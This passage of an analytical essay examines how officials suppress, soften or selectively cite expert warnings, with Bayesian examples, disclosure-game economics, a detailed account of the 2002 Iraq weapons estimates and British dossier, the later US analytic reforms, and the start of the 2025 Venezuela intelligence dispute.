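# When decision-makers distort, suppress or cherry-pick expert warnings: the historical record, the safeguards, and AI advisers

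## How warnings get suppressed, altered or selectively cited

Governments, central banks and companies employ experts partly to learn what might go wrong. Intelligence analysts estimate what a hostile army can do, budget forecasters work out how much a tax cut will cost, epidemiologists project hospital admissions, and testers at AI companies look for dangerous abilities in new models. A warning is a forecast, estimate, test result or assessment that implies a course of action is seriously risky. Leaders often find warnings inconvenient, and in many documented cases somebody suppressed one, reworded it or quoted only the parts that suited them. AI models now provide some of the advice, which raises the same problem in a new form.

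Political scientists who study intelligence agencies call much of this politicisation. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, defined it as the manipulation of estimates to reflect policy preferences. Pillar (2010), in *The Perils of Politicization*, written after 28 years at the CIA, also counted misleading public use of analysis, even when the analysis itself was unaltered. The wider definition seems better, since a leader can deceive people with a report without changing it.

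### The path of a warning

The easiest way for officials to avoid a warning is not to ask the question that would prompt it, a practice called non-commissioning. It leaves no document to leak, and officials can say truthfully that no expert advised against the plan. Asking too often can also skew the advice. Pillar's example is the Bush administration's repeated requests for any links between Iraq and al-Qaida. Each answer may have been careful, but the material accumulated on one side only, and a policymaker reading it could easily forget that the administration's interest had produced it.

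Once drafting begins, most opportunities for distortion involve judgements of degree. Analysts more often have to decide how large an enemy's army is than whether it exists, and Pillar compares such a judgement to a sliding lever that a slight push will move. During the Vietnam War, the US military command wanted the estimate of Communist troop strength kept below a certain figure. The CIA's negotiators achieved this by leaving some militias out of the definition of Communist troops, although intelligence officers thought they belonged in it. Readers had to search footnotes and back pages for the fuller picture. Such editing can distort a warning without adding a false sentence, often just by moving a caveat from the first paragraph to the ninth.

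Experts often censor themselves, softening their advice without being told to because they expect to be punished or ignored for it. Pillar thinks this accounts for far more politicisation than direct pressure does, since analysts read the newspapers and know what the president has promised. He cites the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, when analysts at the National Security Agency had to judge from murky intercepts whether North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers a second time. An agency historian later called the question an "analytic coin toss". The analysts said yes, which was what the Johnson administration wanted, and later research suggests they were wrong. One such case is weak evidence of self-censorship, and Pillar concedes that nobody can show what an agency would have written under a different policy.

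Warnings can also be softened or delayed during review. Managers who fear a dispute with policymakers question unwelcome drafts harder than welcome ones and send them back more often. This tends to delay warnings, and a warning that arrives after the decision is worth little. Some months after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John McCone, the director of the CIA, received a pessimistic draft on Vietnam. He was already out of favour with the White House because his agency had judged that the Soviet Union probably would not put missiles in Cuba. He returned the draft with instructions to heed officials who were more optimistic, and the analysts revised it. Within months, events confirmed the first version, and, according to Pillar, McCone apologised to the analysts.

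Suppression means keeping a warning from the people who were due to receive it, or from the public. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence analysts doubted both the prospects of victory and the reliability of the allied Lebanese militia, which later massacred people in two refugee camps in West Beirut. According to Shlomo Gazit, a former head of Israeli military intelligence whom Rovner quotes, the defence minister and the prime minister did their best to keep the serving head of that service out of cabinet meetings, so the cabinet never heard the dissent. Gazit is hardly neutral, since the dispute involved his old service. Rovner classes the case as neglect, meaning that leaders ignored the intelligence, but if Gazit is right, the two men also withheld it from the other ministers.

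Replacing the adviser affects every later step. A leader can appoint a like-minded chief, who then promotes cooperative subordinates, or can set up a second office to supply reports that the existing office won't. Rovner calls the first method manipulation-by-appointment and thinks it is more common than direct pressure because it carries less risk of scandal. Leaders are entitled to choose their officials, and nobody has to issue an improper order.

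The last step is public use, when decision-makers can cite advice selectively by quoting the parts that favour a decision and leaving out the rest, including the caveats. The best-known example is the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. Experts can do little about this, because their agency has vouched for the individual facts and they aren't authorised to say publicly that those facts don't support what the minister implied. Leaders can also pick whichever adviser agrees with them, or re-run an AI model until it produces the advice they want.

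### What a decision-maker may properly do

Leaders can still reasonably overrule experts. Experts are sometimes badly wrong, as the CIA was about the missiles in Cuba. They can also have their own policies to promote. Rovner notes that intelligence officers sometimes slant or leak estimates to sabotage a decision they dislike. And a warning about one risk seldom settles a choice that involves several. Pillar, who plainly sympathizes with the analysts, still writes that policymakers are obliged to make their own analysis of what they face.

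An official who says "my advisers think this is dangerous and I am doing it anyway" has not distorted the warning. Other people can still weigh it in its original form, and they know who is responsible for the decision. Classifying a warning can also be legitimate if the official gives a reason, such as danger to a source, and the document still goes to everyone with the clearance and the need to read it. A fair test is whether the official would have classified a reassuring report for the same reason.

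Suppression is hard to identify when a manager asks for better work. In the 1980s Robert Gates, then a deputy director of the CIA, edited analysts' drafts closely and sent many back. He said the work was sloppy and of little use to policymakers, but some analysts believed he would approve only hawkish estimates about the Soviet Union. Rovner doesn't settle the dispute, and argues that an outside observer can hardly tell a sincere demand for rigour from a pretext. Pillar's point about uneven review offers a partial test, which is whether drafts with the same flaws but more welcome conclusions were approved without changes. Applying it requires a record of both kinds of draft, which outsiders rarely have.

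### Why a leader would bother

A president has no legal duty to follow an intelligence estimate. Richard Nixon distrusted the CIA, stopped reading its daily summary and relied on Henry Kissinger instead. Why would anyone tamper with advice and risk a scandal when it is easy to ignore?

Rovner argues, in what he calls the oversell model, that leaders want experts' endorsement more than their information. The model applies only when a leader has publicly committed to a policy and faces at least one "critical constituency", a domestic group with the power to wreck the policy or the leader's career. This group may be the voters, the leader's own party, the legislature or a determined single-issue lobby. A leader in that position would look weak if they changed course because of an unwelcome estimate and irrational if they visibly overrode it, but can avoid both by getting the experts to change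 the estimate or seem to agree. Endorsements from intelligence agencies are especially useful because opponents cannot easily rebut secret evidence.

If the model is right, a leader will treat the same advisers differently as the politics change. Lyndon Johnson's record on Vietnam fits this prediction. A Gallup poll in early 1964 found that only 37 percent of Americans gave the war more than fleeting attention, but by the end of 1965 few were unaware of it. Rovner finds that the administration at first ignored intelligence on the war and later politicised it. He also compared the Nixon and Ford administrations on Soviet missiles, and the American and British governments on Iraq, and concluded that domestic politics explained the pattern better than organisational structure or personalities.

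I would put it no higher than "plausible and fairly well supported".

The cases are few and famous, they all concern foreign intelligence, and measuring how controversial an issue was in a given year takes a good deal of judgement. The model also explains little about a manager who softens a draft that voters will never hear of. Pillar's account of self-censorship explains that better. But the two conditions seem a good guide to where to look for open pressure from the top.

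They also suggest that caveats and dissents will go missing first, because those parts of a report are the least useful for persuading people. In *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, an SMU interview about his later book, Rovner says that people who want to use intelligence to win an argument cannot tolerate hedged or inconclusive estimates, so they exaggerate the certainty and pretend there is a firm consensus. A reputation for independence also makes an adviser's endorsement more valuable, which gives decision-makers more reason to fake it.

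### What one favourable study is worth

A small calculation shows how much selective citation can hide. Suppose that a project is either dangerous or not, with even odds. A study of it comes back "safe" with probability 0.3 if there is danger and 0.9 if there is none. When an official commissions one study and publishes whatever it finds, a "safe" result lowers the probability of danger to

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25.

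Now suppose that the official commissions five studies and cites one that came back "safe". The audience learns only that at least one of the five had that result. The probability of this is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, if there is danger, and 1 − 0.1⁵, or nearly 1, if there is none. The probability of danger is therefore 0.83 / (0.83 + 1.00), or about 45%. A careful reader's estimate has fallen about five points from 50%, whereas a single study reported whatever its result would have lowered it by 25 points if it came back "safe".

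A reader who doesn't know about the other four studies will believe 25%. The official may know much worse. If the four unpublished studies were all warnings, the full set of results puts the danger at about 99.9%, and the sentence "a study found the project safe" is still true. (The sums assume that the studies err independently. Five teams working from the same data would tend to err together, which makes a convenient outlier harder to find.)

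An audience can also learn from an official's silence. Suppose everyone knows that there is one study and that the official would publish a "safe" result but withhold a warning. If the official publishes nothing, the audience can infer that the study produced a warning. A warning has probability 0.7 if there is danger and 0.1 if there is none, so if the two were equally likely beforehand, the probability of danger is now 0.7 / 0.8, or about 88%. If the audience thinks there is only an even chance that anyone did a study, silence could also mean that there was no study. Silence then has probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 if there is danger and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if there is none, so the probability of danger is about 61%.

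| What the audience sees and knows | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| The only study, "safe" | 25% |
| One "safe" study out of two | 34% |
| One "safe" study out of five | 45% |
| One "safe" study out of ten | 49% |
| Silence, and a study certainly exists | 88% |
| Silence, with a 50% chance that a study exists | 61% |
| Silence, with a 10% chance that a study exists | 52% |

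Economists worked out general versions of these results in the 1980s, mostly with salesmen and company managers in mind. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can be vague or withhold data but cannot say anything false, and the buyer can tell when something is missing. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything that matters.

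Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates the reasoning with student grades spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume the rest average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grades too, which lowers the average of those still silent to 2.45. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until no one gains by staying silent.

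The five-study case is different because the audience takes in only one result. Milgrom also showed that when a buyer can absorb only some of the data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman shows the most favourable items and the buyer discounts them accordingly. A minister with thirty seconds on the evening news is in roughly the salesman's position. If the audience could read all five studies and knew there were five, it would infer from being shown only one that the other four were less favourable.

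The assumption that most often fails in government is that the audience can tell when information is being withheld. Milgrom pointed out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he did not explore what happens when the buyer cannot. Dye (1985) asked, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, why managers withhold forecasts whose release would move the share price without harming the business. One explanation that grew out of his paper is that a manager may have no forecast and cannot prove it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed the same idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*. Managers with bad news can then pass for managers with no news, so disclosure stays partial. In Smith's version, the more likely a manager is to know nothing, the more bad news goes unreported.

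This is the difference between 88% and 61% in the table, and it is why the existence of a study can matter almost as much as its contents. An official who can keep the commissioning secret already gets most of the benefit of suppression. In Dye's set-up, ignorance is a matter of luck, but an official can also choose it by not commissioning a study. That official has no findings to hide, and others can infer from the silence at most what the official was afraid of finding.

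Real audiences are less suspicious than the ones in the models. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had experimental subjects play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, as theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they hadn't seen, at least without repeated feedback. The figures for silence are therefore a better guide to what a careful reader should conclude than to what the public will. Smith, however, notes that company managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that reputation and fear of lawsuits may be among the reasons. Ministers presumably have similar concerns. The models also rule out false reports, so they cover burying and cherry-picking warnings but not altering them.

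### Experts who agree with the boss

So far, the experts' findings have been honest and the problems have come afterwards. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed how the findings themselves can be distorted even when the boss doesn't want flattery. In the model, as the Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss hires a worker to estimate some quantity and also has a rough estimate of his own. Nobody will ever learn the true answer, so the boss can only tell whether the worker made an effort by comparing the two estimates, and he has to reward closeness. This gives the worker a reason to work out what the boss thinks instead of studying the problem.

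In an invented example, the odds of danger are again even, a boss's hunch is right 60% of the time and an adviser's study is right 80% of the time. If the adviser doesn't know the hunch, reporting the study honestly matches it 56% of the time, against 50% for a guess, so honest work has a small advantage. If the adviser knows the hunch, repeating it matches 100% of the time, and the boss doesn't get the better evidence from the study.

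On this account, a boss who wants good advice should hide his opinion until the advice is in. Overcoming Bias objects that the bosses of real yes-men make their views known, perhaps because they answer to bosses of their own and look foolish when their subordinates disagree with them. That fits politics rather well, and it is consistent with Rovner's description of a leader who needs visible agreement. Ewerhart and Schmitz argue in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that under a well-designed contract the worker will both make the effort and report truthfully, so the conflict between the two isn't inevitable. It's unclear whether a civil service could write such contracts.

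The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the truth never comes out. When it does, as with a forecast of next year's deficit, a boss can reward accuracy, which weakens the adviser's incentive to agree. Warnings often go untested, because if the leader heeds one and drops the plan, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened.

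## Iraq's weapons: the intelligence estimates of 2002 and 2003

In September and October 2002, with a war against Iraq in prospect, the British and American governments each published a summary of secret intelligence on Iraqi chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. American-led forces invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which then searched the country, found no substantial stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme. The analysts had been wrong, and inquiries in both countries thoroughly documented that the public summaries had made their analysis look firmer than it was. Senators, scholars and retired intelligence officers still disagree about whether political pressure contributed to the analysts' errors.

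The leaders in this case welcomed the alarming findings, which supported their policy. The caveats and dissents were the inconvenient parts of the advice.

### How agencies agree on an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint written judgement on a national security question. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) describes the usual steps. Someone in the executive branch, Congress or the military asks for an estimate. A national intelligence officer, the senior official responsible for a region or subject, lists the questions to answer and finds someone to write a draft. Specialists from each agency comment on the draft, then argue over the text in coordination meetings. Outside experts usually read the result, and the heads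 of the agencies approve it at a board, which George Tenet chaired in 2002 as Director of Central Intelligence.

An agency that cannot persuade the others may write a dissenting footnote. Sherman Kent, who ran the estimating board from 1952 to 1967, stressed that the estimate belonged to the director, whom the other agency chiefs could not outvote.

Bargaining can also hide a disagreement, as it did in the 1967 estimate of Communist strength in South Vietnam. The American military command put the total at just under 300,000, while the CIA analyst Sam Adams and several colleagues thought it was close to 500,000. Part-time village militias made up much of the gap. The analysts counted them because they laid mines and booby traps, and the command replied that they were hardly a fighting force. That was a reasonable argument about definitions, but General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander,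 also cabled that journalists would draw gloomy conclusions from a higher total, whatever caveats came with it. The CIA gave way in September, and the final estimate left out the militias. It gave 223,000 to 248,000 troops and guerrillas and listed 75,000 to 85,000 political organisers separately.

### Three weeks in September

By late summer 2002, senior American officials were making a public case against Iraq, but the intelligence agencies had never written an estimate devoted to its weapons programmes. Four Democratic senators asked for one between 9 and 17 September. When another senator remarked that the president lacked such an estimate, Tenet answered that he saw the president six mornings a week. This looks like a mild case of non-commissioning, because the White House was getting plenty of intelligence on Iraq but had not asked for the one document that would have made the agencies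 set out their disagreements side by side. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence blamed the agencies too, for not starting an estimate themselves.

An estimate normally takes three to six months. For this one, four national intelligence officers assembled a draft from the text of earlier papers, circulated it on 23 September and held a single all-day meeting with the agencies' analysts on the 25th. The board approved the estimate on 1 October. The officers did not consult outside experts. The vice chairman of the council that produces estimates told Senate staff that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus", since nobody held a different view.

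The declassified summary, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), opens by claiming that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, if left unchecked, would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. It puts the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons. It also judges that all key parts of the biological programme were active and that Iraq was developing a drone, probably to spread biological agents. It reports that "most agencies" believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

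The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed about the nuclear programme. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep that option open, but it did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq had a full programme. It therefore declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

Much of the argument concerned a type of high-strength aluminium tube that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they probably were not. The State Department agreed and said artillery rockets were a far more likely use. It cited the large quantity Iraq wanted, the way Iraq had tested the tubes and its unusual carelessness about secrecy. Both departments were right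 about the tubes. The Energy Department still accepted the wider conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, because it found the other evidence sufficient.

The phrase "most agencies" could lead readers to overestimate considerably how far independent experts agreed. On the tubes, the majority consisted of the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect intercepts and satellite images but do not weigh evidence from every kind of source. The four agencies that did such analysis split two against two on the tubes and three to one on the nuclear programme as a whole.

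Recorded dissent worked fairly well on the nuclear question, at least for readers with a clearance, because the first paragraph of the key judgments directed them to the State Department's view. It worked less well elsewhere. The passage on Iraq's search for uranium in Africa was on page 24, but the State Department's comment that the claims were "highly dubious" was in an annex on page 84. A State Department analyst who doubted the judgment about the drone never joined the Air Force's dissent, and attributed this to the speed of the process. No agency dissented from the claim, also wrong, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

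### Where the certainty came from

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence compared the estimate with the reports it was based on and concluded that most of the major key judgments overstated the evidence or were not supported by it. Analysts knew that Iraq had possessed such weapons before 1991, had lied about them and was buying equipment with both civilian and military uses, but they did not know whether it still had any of the weapons. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the committee that "we assess that Baghdad has" would have been more accurate than "Baghdad has". The body of the estimate contained caveats like this, but the key judgments, the only part many officials read, sometimes omitted them.

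Some conclusions also rested on a chain of earlier judgements, a practice the committee called layering. The claim that Iraq had restarted chemical production depended largely on a judgement that it had been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. That judgement depended largely on another, that a particular type of tanker truck was a sign of such activity. If, for illustration, each of three links in a chain has an 80% chance of being right given the one before, and nothing else supports the conclusion, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Yet an analyst who treats each link as settled before adding the next can feel quite sure of the conclusion.

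A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reached similar conclusions. *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of its report, describes how a reasonable suspicion became a presumption. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts treated the rocket explanation as a cover story, so they took evidence against the nuclear theory as evidence of Iraqi deception. Nearly all the information on mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him were circulating in the agencies before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations in February 2003, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from his speech.

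### The white paper

On 4 October 2002, three days after the board approved the classified estimate, Tenet released an unclassified version, the CIA paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its key judgments followed the estimate's almost line by line, with some changes.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
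| Chemical stockpile | Probably 100 to 500 tons, though "we have little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tons |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some" specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
| Nuclear weapon this decade | Probable, with a State Department dissent | Probable, with no dissent |
| Drone | Probably for biological agents, with an Air Force dissent | "Most analysts" think it is probably for biological agents |
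| Delivery of biological weapons | Bombs, missiles, sprayers and covert operatives | The same, "including potentially against the US Homeland" |

The Air Force, the service with the most expertise on drones, thought the drone was so small that its main purpose had to be reconnaissance. The white paper obscured or omitted technical dissents in two disputes, and in both the dissenters were the government's leading specialists.

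The paper had begun separately from the estimate. The deputies' committee of the National Security Council, made up of senior officials from the White House and the departments, had asked for it in May. In the autumn, the drafters borrowed the estimate's key judgments because their own summary was weak. The officer in charge was the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, a post Pillar held from 2000 to 2005. He told Senate staff that he had advised the drafter in May to avoid "we", since nobody yet knew which body would issue the paper. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that the statements under it were assessments.

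The stylistic explanation may well be sincere, since he could read the committee a note from May that gave the same explanation. But a similar white paper in 1998 used "we" only once and still expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently". Pillar told the PBS programme *Frontline* in 2006 that the 2002 paper was meant to strengthen the public case for war, and that he regretted his part in it.

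Other officials told the committee that unclassified papers never mention disputes between agencies, because a hostile government could learn which cover stories sound believable. That is a legitimate reason for secrecy in principle, but a weak justification in the case of the tubes. The white paper disclosed that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons. It left out only how expert those specialists were, which would have been very useful for American voters to know and would have helped Iraq little.

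The white paper also left out the estimate's discussion of when Iraq might use its weapons. The estimate said that Iraq seemed for now to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States but would probably attempt them if it feared an attack that threatened the regime's survival, which meant that an invasion could provoke them. Officials said they omitted the section because they had low confidence in it, because it would have told Saddam what they thought he was thinking, and because the paper was only supposed to cover what Iraq possessed. The last reason is hard to reconcile with the added phrase about the American homeland, which concerns use. The CIA declassified part of the missing judgement after senators pressed for it, shortly before Congress voted to authorise force.

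### The British dossier

The British government had published its own dossier on 24 September, under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the body of senior officials that issues Britain's agreed assessments. Tony Blair wrote in the foreword that Iraq's military planning allowed for some of its weapons to be ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them. The intelligence concerned battlefield munitions, but the dossier didn't say so, and some newspapers took the claim to mean missiles that could reach British bases in Cyprus. President Bush repeated the claim in a radio address four days later and attributed it to the British government.

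The report had reached the Secret Intelligence Service third-hand, from an Iraqi military source through two intermediaries. The service withdrew it in 2004.

Blair's staff took a close interest in the drafting of the dossier. Writing for the Foreign Policy Research Institute in 2011, Rovner quotes emails in which they worried that it would read as argument by assertion and looked for ways to give it the authority of secret sources. One press officer suggested issuing it in the Joint Intelligence Committee's name to make it "more interesting to the media". The foreword to the final version said that the government could not publish everything it knew.

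Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, objected to a sentence in a late draft in another email, which was disclosed at Lord Hutton's inquiry into the death of the weapons expert David Kelly. The sentence said that Saddam was prepared to use chemical and biological weapons if he believed his regime was under threat. Powell pointed out that this supported the argument that Iraq would be dangerous only if Britain attacked it. John Scarlett, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee, removed the condition about a threat to the regime, and later said that the intelligence justified the change. Officials in London and Washington left very similar warnings out of their public papers but gave different reasons.

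### What the inquiries examined

The 2004 Senate inquiry interviewed more than 200 people and reviewed over 30,000 pages, but the White House refused to give it the president's daily intelligence briefs. The inquiry put most of the blame on the intelligence agencies, but also found that the white paper had misrepresented their judgements to the public. The committee's two parties agreed to leave the question of how officials had used intelligence in their speeches to a second phase, because it was too divisive for an election year (Tomes, 2015, *On the Politicization of Intelligence*).

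The second phase ended in June 2008, under a Democratic majority. The committee found that many of the administration's statements about weapons had matched the intelligence of the time, though they left out its uncertainties and the disputes behind it. It also found that the intelligence did not support statements implying that Iraq and al-Qaida were partners, or suggesting that Saddam was ready to give terrorists weapons for attacks on the United States. John D. Rockefeller, the chairman, said that the administration had presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or non-existent. Most of the committee's Republicans voted against the report.

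The Robb-Silberman commission did see the articles on Iraq's weapons in the daily briefs, and found many of the same flaws in them. The articles were short, had attention-grabbing headlines and expressed little uncertainty. A series of briefs could also seem to provide growing confirmation when every item came from the same source. The commission's terms of reference did not cover how policymakers used the intelligence.

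In Britain, Lord Butler's review of July 2004 covered both the intelligence and its use. It found that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available evidence, and that the dossier did not make clear how thin that evidence was. It criticised the dossier for not saying what kind of weapon the 45-minute claim referred to, and said this had led to suspicions that the claim was included because it was eye-catching. Butler found no deliberate distortion and blamed no individual.

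Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in July 2016 after seven years, had a much wider remit, from the approach to war to its aftermath. Chilcot concluded that Blair's government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that the Joint Intelligence Committee should have made the limits of the evidence clear to Blair. He found no evidence that Downing Street had improperly influenced the dossier's text. He noted that Blair's foreword expressed what Blair believed, which differed from the committee's conclusions.

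### Pressure or error

Neither American inquiry found evidence that pressure had changed a judgement about Iraq's weapons. The Senate committee's chairman repeatedly asked anyone who had felt pressured to come forward, and staff asked about pressure in their interviews. One State Department analyst came forward at a closed hearing, but his complaint was about Cuba. An under secretary had berated him for rewriting part of a speech on Cuban biological weapons and later tried to have him moved to other work. CIA analysts who had briefed Vice President Dick Cheney said he asked probing questions without pushing them towards an answer.

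Three Democratic members of the committee, Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, attached their own dissent. They cited Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, who had reviewed the agency's work and described heavy, repetitive requests for papers on the same subjects. They also cited the CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who told the committee he had not seen such "hammering" in 32 years at the agency. But Kerr thought nobody had changed a judgement as a result, and the ombudsman reported that everyone he asked denied being pushed into analysis they were uncomfortable with.

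Part of the disagreement is about what counts as pressure. Rovner distinguishes direct politicisation, in which a leader uses rewards or threats to change a conclusion, from indirect politicisation, in which leaders only signal what they would like to hear. The inquiries mostly tested for the first kind. An analyst who had unconsciously favoured the welcome answer would truthfully have told Senate staff that nobody had pressured him. But a claim of indirect politicisation is very hard to refute because it doesn't depend on witnesses, so its supporters have to show that the analysis changed in ways that new evidence cannot explain.

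Rovner's evidence is mainly about timing. He argues in the FPRI essay that American and British analysts were candid about how little they knew until mid-2002. They then became much more confident as the two governments began to need public support, as his theory of motive predicts. No earlier estimate had put the chemical stockpile above 100 tons. The new estimate's upper limit of 500 tons was based on the size of Iraq's arsenal before the 1991 war. But its claim that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year was based on suspected movements of weapons that spring, so new evidence, though weak, explains some of the shift.

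Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote extensively on intelligence failure and studied this case for the CIA, gave more weight to ordinary error. He argued that the analysts' main inference was plausible, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden weapons programmes before and was behaving as if he still had something to hide. Few people imagined that he might have disarmed and still be obstructing inspectors. Jervis thought the analysts' real failing was that they did not notice, or tell their readers, that their confidence came much more from this general picture than from specific reports. He also pointed out that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had such weapons, although their governments had no reason to want that conclusion.

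The comparison with al-Qaida seems to me to favour Jervis.

Officials pressed analysts hardest on Iraq's supposed links to al-Qaeda, and the analysts largely resisted. In June 2002 the CIA's counterterrorism centre issued a paper whose stated approach was "purposefully aggressive". The agency's Middle East analysts objected, and one complained to the ombudsman. The paper still reported no conclusive evidence of cooperation on specific attacks. A small team under Douglas Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief, then prepared a rival briefing. The team left out a slide on the agencies' supposed analytical failings when it briefed CIA director George Tenet, but restored it when it briefed the White House. Two of Feith's staff also attended a meeting on the CIA's next paper and raised numerous objections. The analysts changed some wording but kept their conclusions.

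The worst errors were about Iraq's weapons, although by most accounts analysts faced more pressure over its possible ties to al-Qaida. This suggests that pressure was not the main cause of error. Pillar argues, however, that an agency can resist policymakers only so often, and that the dispute over al-Qaida left analysts with little will to raise doubts about weapons that almost everyone already believed existed. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it.

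The Democratic senators also thought it was no coincidence that the errors in the estimate all ran in the same direction. That pattern is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a shared assumption would also have produced it. In 1991 the agencies had discovered that Iraq was much closer to a nuclear bomb than they had thought, and they were anxious not to underestimate it again.

Pressure more convincingly explains why nobody corrected the mistakes. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of the programmes described in the estimate, yet the agencies reconsidered very little. Rovner suggests that publication had made a retreat embarrassing. On the day before Powell's speech, a CIA official replied by email to a colleague who had doubts about Curveball. He wrote that the war would happen whatever the source had or hadn't said, but that they still owed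 somebody "a sentence or two of warning". He assumed that the decision had been taken, without any politician telling him to keep quiet. This is close to the self-censorship that Pillar describes.

The analysts probably reached the wrong answer mostly on their own, and the political climate made them more certain of it and slower to check it. The public summaries are easier to judge, because the people who approved them had the deleted caveats in front of them, whatever the reason for each deletion.

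### The reforms

In December 2004, Congress passed an intelligence reform act that created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee all the agencies and required the new office to set analytic standards. These became Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2007 and revised in 2015. The directive requires analysis to be objective, timely, independent of political considerations and based on all available sources. Analysts must also describe how reliable their sources are, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgement differs from an earlier one. The 2015 version assigns probability ranges to terms, such as 55 to 80% for "likely" and 80 to 95% for "very likely".

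Several of these rules seem to address faults in the 2002 estimate. An analyst who followed them could not have written "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" without stating how probable this was and on what evidence. The rules would have done less to correct the underlying presumption, since an analyst can sincerely assign a 90% probability to something false. They also bind only analysts, so a president or press secretary can still leave the probabilities out of a speech.

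The 2004 act also required the director's office to designate someone to whom analysts could bring complaints of politicisation. The CIA had had an ombudsman for this purpose since 1992, and the complaint of June 2002 had exposed a weakness in the arrangement. The ombudsman interviewed about two dozen people and judged the paper sound. But he reported to Tenet, whose deputy for analysis had asked the analysts who wrote it to stretch the evidence as far as it would go. The new ombudsman covers all the agencies but is still part of the director's office, which would matter in the 2025 dispute over Venezuela.

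The estimates also changed. By 2007 they included a box explaining what phrases such as "we judge" mean, and the heads of the collecting agencies had to submit formal assessments of their own sources. Disagreements became easier to find. The white paper of 2002 had named no dissenting agency, but when the government released the key judgments of its November 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, it disclosed that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence in one of the main findings. But publication remained at the discretion of the director, Mike McConnell, who only weeks earlier had told the agencies that key judgments should as a rule stay classified.

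## The 2025 US assessment of Venezuela and the Tren de Aragua gang

The reforms that followed Iraq faced a hard test in the spring of 2025, when the National Intelligence Council contradicted a claim that President Donald Trump had used to justify deporting Venezuelans. The council is the group of senior analysts in the office of the Director of National Intelligence who write the intelligence agencies' joint assessments. An aide to Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, pressed the council to reconsider. The council kept its conclusion, and Gabbard dismissed its two leaders.

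### Why the finding mattered in court

The Tren de Aragua gang formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and later spread abroad alongside Venezuelan migrants. Days after Trump took office in January 2025, his adviser Stephen Miller asked the agencies whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang to invade the United States. Julia Curlee, then an official at the White House's National Security Council, passed on the request. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls that the question repeated the conditions for using the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 almost word for word.

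The Alien Enemies Act lets a president detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government attempts or threatens an invasion or "predatory incursion". The government had last used it in the Second World War. Congress had not declared war on Venezuela, so Trump needed to link Tren de Aragua to a foreign government. On 15 March he invoked the Act, claiming that Venezuela's government was behind the gang. The Spokesman-Review reported that the administration used this claim to send Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador without due process.

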